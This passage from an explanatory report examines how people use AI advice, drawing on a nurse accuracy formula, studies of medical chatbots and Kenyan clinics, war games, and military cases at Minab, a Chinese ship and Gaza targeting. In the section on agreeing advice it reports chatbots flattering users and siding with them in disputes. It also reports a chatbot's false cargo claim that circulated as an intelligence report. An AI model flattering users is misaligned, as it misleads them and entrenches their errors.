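The experiments also gave everyone a visible recommendation to accept or reject. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a different danger, which it calls the triage trap. In its example, aircraft are running out of fuel, the AI highlights a single building, and the commander decides about that building without seeing the alternatives that the software filtered out. The commander may weigh the recommendation carefully and still choose badly. Researchers could test for this by removing the best option from half the participants' screens and counting how many ask about other options.

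## Whether people decide better with AI advice

Someone who follows AI advice without a second thought may still decide better than someone who weighs it carefully, if the advice is good enough. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs to go to hospital, the result depends on four numbers:

- *p* is the share of questions the person gets right alone.
- *a* is the share the AI gets right.
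- *s* is the chance that a person who was wrong switches to correct advice.
- *w* is the chance that a person who was right switches to wrong advice.

Suppose the person and the AI make their errors independently, so that a question that misleads one is no more likely than any other to mislead the other. Then:

final accuracy = p + (1 − p)as − p(1 − a)w

The second term counts the mistakes that the advice corrects, and the third counts the new mistakes it causes. Suppose a nurse is right in 80 of 100 cases and an AI is right in 95. When they disagree, the nurse switches to correct advice half the time and to wrong advice one time in five. The AI gets 19 of the nurse's 20 wrong answers right, and the nurse accepts 9.5 of these corrections. The AI disputes four of the nurse's 80 right answers, and the nurse gives up 0.8 of them. On average, the nurse ends up right in 88.7 cases, but would have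 been right in 95 by always copying the AI.

| How the nurse uses the advice | a | s | w | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Weighs it, as in the example | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 88.7% |
| Always follows it | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Follows it only when it is right | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Weighs it as before, with a better AI | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 89.7% |

The best argument for deference is that the AI can correct 19 of the nurse's mistakes, while the nurse can catch only four of the AI's. A nurse who accepted wrong advice one time in five would have to accept more than 83 percent of the correct advice to do better than the AI. Few people can tell good advice from bad that reliably on questions they have just got wrong. Experiments on automation bias mostly measure *w*, but *s*, the willingness to accept good advice, matters almost five times as much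 in this example.

But the formula counts all mistakes equally. If a nurse sends a healthy person to hospital, that person loses an evening, whereas someone sent home with a heart attack may die. A more accurate method can therefore be more dangerous if it makes more of the serious mistakes.

### When both rely on the same bad data

People and AI systems often make errors for the same reason. In the earlier blood thinner example, the dosing software and the pharmacist both relied on a weight that was three years out of date. Suppose bad records mislead both the person and the AI in ten cases out of 100, and the earlier accuracy figures hold for the other 90. A person who always follows the AI is then right in 85.5 percent of cases instead of 95. That is still better than the 72 percent they would get unaided, so they have no reason to prefer their own first answer. But if the developer tested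 the AI on good records, it is much less accurate in use than it was in testing.

Agreement also becomes much less reassuring. With independent errors, the person and the AI are both wrong in only one case in 100, so when they agree, they are wrong about one time in 77. With the bad records, that rises to about one time in seven. A hospital that treats the pharmacist's approval as an independent second opinion would therefore greatly overestimate how safe it is.

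Correcting an error in the record takes new evidence, which people cannot get by deferring to the AI or by thinking carefully about the same record. A doctor may find the mistake by weighing the patient, and a targeting officer may find it by ordering a new photograph. The argument for deference is weakest when the person can get information that the AI does not have.

### People with AI, compared with either alone

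In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The differences were 0.64 and 0.23 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual results vary. The experiments were from January 2020 to June 2023, and most used older kinds of AI that did not generate text.

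The result depended heavily on which of them was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. One team ran the same experiment with different kinds of material, and the AI was right 73 percent of the time in both of these tasks:

- In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with AI 90 percent.
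- In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and people with AI 69 percent, so they would have done better to copy the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. The formula gives another reason. If the nurse's AI improves from 95 to 99 percent and the nurse's habits stay the same, the nurse improves by only one point, and the gap between them grows from about six points to nine.

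The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. This was much the same pattern as before.

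However, only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91 percent can show whether AI helped people, but not whether people using AI did better than the AI alone. The results also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, and they vary so widely that the average predicts little about any one hospital or office. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

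Comparing the combination with "the better of the two" is also somewhat unfair, because researchers learn which is better only after the experiment, and a hospital choosing software usually doesn't know. Where law or ethics requires a person to decide, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, comparing the combination with people alone may be more useful.

Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the whole task. This may be because each could do what it does best, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer one people gained more from AI that explained its advice.

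AI advice can both help and mislead people, even specialists. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined 736 paired decisions about skin conditions that 46 doctors made with help from a language model. The invitation did not tell the doctors that the model's answer or its citations would be wrong for some questions. Their accuracy rose, but they also relied on the model when they should not have.

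### Members of the public asking about symptoms

Unlike a nurse's software, which reads the patient's record, a chatbot has only the information the user types. This can make *a*, the accuracy of the advice, much lower in use than in a test. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference.

The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a severe headache that could be a bleed around the brain. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, three language models available in 2024. The rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

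Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, significantly less often than people who didn't use them. They chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent, about as often as people who didn't use the models.

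The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, partly because users left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the same brain bleed in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

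Users then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. The conditions users finally listed were correct only slightly more often.

GPT-4o alone chose the right action 64.7 percent of the time, while participants overall did so about 43 percent of the time. According to the formula, GPT-4o's users would have reached about 58 percent if they had received advice as good as its own answers and had switched as readily as the nurse. The researchers detected no benefit for these users. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did much better than the human participants, so a company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients may badly overestimate how much it helps.

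The participants were acting out illnesses they didn't have. A frightened person might describe the pain more fully, or might panic and leave more out. The comparison group also had good alternatives, so the trial provides little evidence about people who can't easily find reliable medical information.

Better models may narrow the gap, but later tests don't settle this. In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health, a newer OpenAI service, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a response to that test, found that more natural conversation improved accuracy by 6.4 points, and that making a model pick from options A to D caused some of the failures. It does not conclude that natural conversation solves the problem. Both tests used descriptions written by researchers, so they leave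 out the step at which Bean's participants lost much of the benefit.

Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*. They found that language models chose the right level of care 58 to 76 percent of the time, and laypeople 47 to 62 percent. The ranges overlap, so a sensible person could do better than a weak model. The researchers make no blanket recommendation for or against these tools.

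### An AI that checks the clinician's notes

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried an AI tool that advises clinicians without their having to ask. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, and who often have no specialist to consult. The tool, AI Consult, is based on GPT-4o and checks the officers' notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has a suggestion, and red for a serious concern, which the officer must acknowledge before going on.

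*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without an AI decision support tool. Outside doctors reviewed notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found that officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of these officers' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other officers' patients, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

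The reviewers saw only the officers' notes. AI Consult prompts officers to fill gaps in those notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

A later randomised trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, therefore followed the patients. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and again used GPT-4o. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failure occurred in 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others.

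The unadjusted rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for the officer and the clinic, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with it, with an uncertainty range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The direction changed because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, for example, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the adjusted result as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Given the trial's results, a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

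The officers wrote better notes with the tool, and a panel was more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But they often ignored good advice, which was a much bigger problem in these clinics than accepting bad advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel considered 716 of these responses unjustified, and at least 634 of those were to alerts it had rated safe and appropriate.

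Timing may be one reason. Korom and colleagues found that some officers wrote up a visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when it was awkward to change the plan. Penda responded by coaching officers and showing each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Officers began to act on more of the alerts. The randomised trial added no such incentives, which may help explain why so much advice went unused. But an officer judged on unresolved alerts also has a reason to satisfy alerts that are wrong.

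GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, and Penda designed the tool so that its model could be replaced. But most of the red alerts were already sound, so getting officers to act on them would probably help more than a more accurate model would, unless that model's explanations were also more convincing.

The tool is most useful when it leads a clinician to new evidence. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged the baby's fast heart rate and suggested checking the heart. Njeri heard a murmur with a stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The alert only had to be right that the heart was worth checking, because the stethoscope exam provided information that wasn't in the notes. We can't tell from one case how often this happens. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about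 half the time.

### Advice that agrees with the user

In personal disputes, a chatbot may make the same mistake as the user because it takes the user's side. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. If a user is right 80 percent of the time, an adviser that always agrees with them is also right 80 percent of the time, which looks respectable in a test. But the user's accuracy stays at 80 percent however much they trust the adviser, and they may become more certain of the answers they got wrong.

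Real chatbots agree with users more often than people do, though not always. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models told the writer they were not at fault in an average of 51 percent of them.

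The researchers then tested whether this affects people. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a model set up either to take their side or not to. On a seven-point scale, those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in an experiment with imagined disputes. In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more.

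Cheng and colleagues published a longer version in *Science* in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 people. They again found that a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict.

The effect on people's attitudes is clearer than the effect on their decisions, because the researchers asked what participants intended to do, not what they later did. Readers' votes are also an imperfect guide to who was wrong, since the readers too heard only one side. Both experiments in the 2025 version compared a flattering AI with a more critical one, so they do not show whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than no advice, or worse than a loyal friend who also takes the user's side. The better ratings for flattering answers fit what Sharma and colleagues found in users' ratings of Claude.

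### War games without an answer key

Strategy is harder to test because nobody knows the right answer. A good plan can fail through bad luck, and a real crisis happens only once. Researchers therefore compare language models with human experts in war games, in which players make decisions in an invented conflict.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the choices of human experts with those of teams simulated by language models in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. The experts and the simulated teams agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The simulated teams' choices also depended on the model and its instructions. Asking the model to write out a discussion among the players, rather than just list the team's actions, changed how many actions the team took and how aggressive they were. In the written discussions,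 the simulated players hardly responded to one another.

A model's sensitivity to instructions is a stronger reason for caution than its disagreement with experts, because a model can disagree with experts and still be right. If the same model recommends a blockade when a staff officer words the question one way and negotiations when the officer words it another way, at least one of the answers depends more on the wording than on the crisis.

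The study compared models and experts playing separately, so it can't show whether officers choose better with a model's advice. It also tested models from early 2024 or before, and newer ones may be less sensitive to how a question is worded. A military staff could check its own model for this sensitivity by giving it the same problem in several forms, though consistent answers would not prove that the plan was good.

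## Wrong AI advice in military operations

Researchers who run experiments know which advice was wrong, but in a real war outsiders usually learn of an error only when it has serious consequences, and then they depend on satellite photographs, leaks and official inquiries. Enough detail is public to follow three recent cases step by step: an American strike on a school in Iran, a Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded, and Israel's use of software to nominate people for attack in Gaza. Much of the evidence in all three comes from unnamed officials.

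### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other sources put the death toll at 156 (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026), at least 175 (The Intercept, *Pentagon Report*, 2026) and 182 (Iranian state media, cited by Egypt Independent).

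The evidence of American responsibility for the strike is strong, although by July the administration had not directly accepted blame. Two officials told The Intercept that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

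The school building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. Satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show separate entrances from about the same time and an outdoor play area from 2017. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) concluded from the damage that the school was probably hit in a precision strike on the neighbouring complex. The missiles therefore seem to have gone where the planners sent them, and the mistake was about what the building was.

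Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. But the leaked accounts of the inquiry describe an old record that nobody corrected rather than a decision to attack a school.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

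People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that the Maven Smart System, which uses AI, then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, EconoTimes reports. It is less clear whether a language model was involved. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets that day. But in the Semafor news article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes Claude's job as scanning and summarising documents. Neither account shows that Claude proposed the school.

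People had several chances to notice the mistake before the launch.

| Check | What it could have shown | What has come out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews over the years | New walls, separate entrances, a play area | Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, according to the Los Angeles Times |
| Target vetting, an optional test of the underlying intelligence | That the label no longer fitted the site | It is unclear whether anyone started this process |
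| A last look 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Differences between old and new photographs | Semafor's sources call this normal practice, but it is unclear whether anyone requested a detailed comparison for this site |
| Assessment by civilian-harm specialists | A school and a clinic beside the base | The specialists did not assess the site, according to Bloomberg, which links their absence to staff cuts and decisions about their role |
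| Approval by a commander | Any of these problems, if the commander asked | The Pentagon has not published its account of the approval |

The phrase "outdated intelligence" explains less than it seems to. The Decoder cites the New York Times for the claim that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence, the entrances and the play area were all in place by then. If the date is right, a careful person could have found reasons to doubt the label even in the old imagery, as the analyst did in 2019. Planners probably needed to check the label against the imagery more than they needed newer imagery.

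Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If CNN and Bloomberg are both right, staff trusted the software's recommendation but dismissed its warning, which would have slowed them down. Automation bias alone would not explain why they followed only the output that let them continue.

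This reading is uncertain for two reasons. The alerts may not have come from Maven itself. And if a large share of the records were old, staff may have seen so many alerts that the one for the school barely stood out. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data were 10 or 20 years old.

### Were people or software to blame?

Semafor published its article in March, less than three weeks after the strike. Albergotti spoke to former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and they blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. The compound was probably a "deliberate target", which planners select long in advance. Central Command would have kept it on a list that was compiled over decades and that military lawyers could scrutinize. AI, by contrast, mostly helped identify unknown or moving targets. The article also argues that AI would have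 been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search could have revealed the school and even a scan of Iranian business listings did reveal it.

Bloomberg's investigation came out in September. Its sources said that some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.

The two reports agree more than their headlines suggest. Semafor mainly explains the human error that produced a false record. Bloomberg helps explain why no one corrected the record before the missiles were launched. Staff can trust software too much even when a person made the original error.

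Bloomberg's and Semafor's accounts conflict over how much AI had to do with this target. Bloomberg's deserves more weight because its sources took part in the internal review, while much of Semafor's describes what would normally have happened. Still, unnamed officials can have reasons to prefer one explanation, since blaming the software makes commanders look less careless and blaming analysts protects a programme the Pentagon wants to expand.

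Some headlines go well beyond Bloomberg's findings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) blames only AI in its title, but its text lists overreliance on AI as one cause alongside old intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

According to Bloomberg, the program the military used repeated the error that Semafor claims AI would probably have avoided. A program that compared satellite photographs, or checked each target against a public map, might well have caught it. But software can detect a school only if someone connects it to data that show one and sets it up to check for schools.

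If Maven took the label from the target database, its recommendation added no evidence that the label was right. A planner who saw the label in both the database and the recommendation would have had only one source for it, as with the outdated weight in the blood thinner example.

### The same mistake without AI

The error could have happened without AI. A very similar one did in May 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war over Kosovo, killing three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that officers had used a faulty method to locate the arms agency, and that the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. An intelligence officer told colleagues he had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead.

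More time would not have guaranteed a better result in Minab either, since people had already reviewed the building several times over the years. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, but also that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017, when the project began, he could barely find people to do it, so the skills needed to catch Maven's errors were already scarce.

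AI probably made it harder to learn from the first mistake. In a slow campaign, commanders who discover on the first day that a target was a school can check the rest of the list before the second day. In Iran, American forces hit so many targets on the first day that any similar errors on the list could have caused harm before anyone learned from Minab.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths in past operations often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Lewis said AI that simply copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error". He thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

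### An inquiry that remains unpublished

The investigators submitted detailed findings to the Pentagon's Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to say by 26 October when they would be published.

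Two days after Crow's letter, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

This leaves the human approval as the least documented step. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, and it could be true however carefully or carelessly that person reviewed the target. Bloomberg likewise described Maven as informing a human decision. Records from the targeting process might show whether Maven or a person first proposed the site for the opening day, what the approving officer had on the screen,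 how long the officer looked, and who dismissed any alert. Until the Pentagon publishes them, the public knows that several checks failed but not which failure mattered most.

### The Chinese ship

The second case caused no deaths, and the public evidence for it is weaker. It comes from a CNN report of 18 September 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which cites four unnamed people. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and other outlets' reports relied on CNN, so they do not independently confirm the story. Neither the Pentagon nor the commands involved responded to requests for comment.

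Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out the sequence, which took place in the spring, during the war with Iran:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command questioned an AI chatbot, using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted signals and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
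3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. American forces prepared to intercept the ship and sent aircraft into the air.
5. Officials looked at the underlying intelligence, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

Some of these steps have better support than others. All four sources described plans to intercept the ship. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already flying. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The claim about war is also a prediction, since a boarding might have led to shooting, or to an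 embarrassing search and a diplomatic protest.

AI contributed more directly here than in Minab, where Maven apparently passed on a false label that people had left in a database. In the ship case, the chatbot itself produced the false claim. It is unclear whether the chatbot misread an item on the manifest or wrongly connected the manifest to the intercepted signals. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because an analyst can catch the first mistake by reading the manifest but needs to know the signals well to catch the second.

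Using AI to format the report probably made the claim more persuasive, though the formatting did not make it any less true. Military readers see many intelligence reports in the same layout, and normally take that layout as a sign that a trained person has compared the sources and chosen the wording carefully. A reader might have asked where the chatbot's raw answer came from, but had much less reason to ask this about a report in the familiar layout. Officials seem to have learned that AI was involved only when they looked into the report shortly before the operation.

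The analyst had the first chance to catch the error and evidently missed it. It is unclear whether a supervisor reviewed the report before it circulated. CNN found that different parts of the American military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Whether an analyst must attach source documents to an AI-written claim may therefore depend on the office.

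The later check worked because the original intelligence still existed and did not support the report. That kind of check would not have been enough in Minab, because the target database contained the same wrong label. Officials would have needed the 2019 note or a fresh look at the site to catch the error.

It would help to know why the officials checked the underlying intelligence. If they always do this before boarding a foreign ship, the process worked, though very late. If one officer happened to be suspicious, the military was lucky, and the next false report may get through. Intercepting a single Chinese ship is also unusual and politically dangerous, which probably gave senior people more reason to ask questions than they would have about one building among a thousand targets.

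People have made this kind of mistake without chatbots. In 1993 American officials insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. AI may make such false alarms more common, because it lets one analyst write a finished report that sounds expert without consulting anyone who knows the subject. Without AI, an analyst might have had to ask an expert on nuclear equipment what the items on the manifest were, and the expert might have said they were harmless.

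### Lavender and the Gospel

The third case concerns a method rather than a single mistake. The Israeli military reportedly used it on thousands of people. +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the main account in April 2024. It drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza.

According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were right. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to treat Lavender's list much like an order, without examining why the software had chosen each person. One of these officers reported the 20-second checks that a target was male, and described his own role as "a stamp of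 approval". Another program signalled when a marked man had entered his family home, where aircraft often bombed him.

A related system, the Gospel, recommends buildings rather than people as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until January 2023, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that with its new system it produced 100 in a single day. The army has confirmed that it uses the Gospel and describes the output as a recommendation to an analyst. Its stated aim is a complete match between what the software recommends and what the analyst identifies. Such a match could mean that the software is as good as a careful analyst, or that analysts agree with whatever it recommends.

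The army disputes +972's account of Lavender. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own rules.

Both sides agree that a system combines intelligence about individuals and that officers use the result when they choose targets. They disagree about whether the system scores people and, above all, about what the officers do next. An army rule that requires independent examination doesn't show that officers followed it during a bombing campaign, and six officers may not have seen how every unit worked.

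Later reporting in the Washington Post led Kahn and colleagues to doubt the 20-second figure in particular. The Post also reported in December 2024 that senior Israeli officers had been arguing since before the war about whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny. The army has not released records that would show how long reviewers took, so outsiders can't check the figure.

The length of the review may matter less than the information the reviewer has. In twenty seconds, a reviewer can hear that a voice on a telephone is a man's. That check could reveal that a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but not that he had passed it to his brother. Spending ten minutes on the same data that Lavender had used might help little, but a reviewer with a recent report from an informant might see within a minute that the software had the wrong person. Investigators should therefore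 ask how long the officers took, what information they had and how often they rejected a name.

The officer's account also suggests that a lack of time may not fully explain the short reviews. He said he handled dozens of names a day, and sixty names at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. He may have had other work, or commanders may have wanted the names at once, but a unit that wanted longer reviews could probably have found some time for them.

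If +972's sources are right, AI affected both who was marked and how many people were marked. A 10 percent error rate among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked, though nobody outside the army knows how many of them it attacked. The sample was also a weak test because it apparently measured whether people had a connection to Hamas or another armed group, and people can have such a connection without being fighters. A source told +972 that the data used to train the system had included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry. The software could then learn to mark people who resembled police officers or civil defence workers, and a reviewer who used the same loose definition would count them as correct.

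Armies have killed the wrong people on weak intelligence without such software, as in the American strike in Kabul. People could have drawn up a careless list by hand, but they could hardly have made one this long so quickly. At an hour per name, 37,000 names would take 18 people about a year. Without the software, commanders would have had to work from a shorter list or accept even weaker evidence for each name.

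The Gaza case also differs from the other two because, by +972's account, commanders had an estimate of how often the list was wrong before they approved its use. In the other two, nobody seems to have intended to hit a school or chase a harmless ship.

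## Who answers in law for a wrongful strike

A strike that kills civilians can break international humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought, without anyone being guilty of a crime. Lawyers therefore first ask whether the attackers broke a rule, then who, if anyone, committed a crime and whether the state must compensate the victims. Several have worked through these questions for the strike on the school in Minab, though most wrote in March or April, before Bloomberg reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site.

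### What attackers must do before they fire

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must also take constant care to spare civilians and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the general duty of precaution as customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty.

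What is feasible depends on the time, the danger and the equipment available. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile may have to act on one radar reading. The planners of the Minab strike were targeting a fixed building and had satellite pictures of it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says their use of years-old data is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify. It adds that American doctrine does not let targeting officers accept a label from a database without checking it.

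An AI recommendation does not discharge this duty. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, points out that planners can choose which data such a platform uses and have it flag old records. Bo argues that setting up the system badly, so that it used outdated data, would itself be a failure of precaution. So the duty can reach people who configured the software weeks before the attack. It can also reach senior commanders, because a junior officer can ask for a new photograph of one building, but only someone much higher up can order staff to update the whole database.

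The United Nations mission found that two missiles hit the school, and that the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes*, 2026). Just Security counts three hits and asks whether anyone reassessed the target between them. If the planners programmed all the missiles in advance, nobody may have had a chance to stop the second one, but the planners would then have to explain why they left no pause between strikes.

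### An honest mistake

The law judges attackers on the information they had or could reasonably have obtained, not on what came out later. The classic case is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because his belief was honest, given the facts as they appeared to him.

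Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of mistaking a civilian building for a military one. On the American view, the attack is lawful if the attackers believed reasonably and in good faith that the building was military. Others say the target must actually be military, and that a reasonable mistake only removes the blame. This matters to the victims, because a state owes them reparation only if it broke a rule. An unreasonable mistake is a breach on either view.

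Software can make a weak belief look well founded. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the old label, it may have "laundered" the error by giving it an air of analytical confidence. If the army never taught an officer that the tool copies labels from an old database, the officer has a better excuse for trusting the label, and the army bears more of the responsibility.

The table shows how these rules, and those on war crimes, apply to an officer who approves a strike on a school because software mistook it for a military building and recommended it as a target.

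| What the officer did | Breach of the duty to verify? | War crime? | Does the state owe reparation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked recent photographs, which were misleading | No | No | Disputed; no on the American view |
| Had time to check but did not, and believed the record was current | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Saw a warning that the record was old, had time to check, and approved anyway | Yes | Disputed; possibly, if recklessness is enough | Yes |
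| Knew that the building was a working school | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### When a mistake becomes a crime

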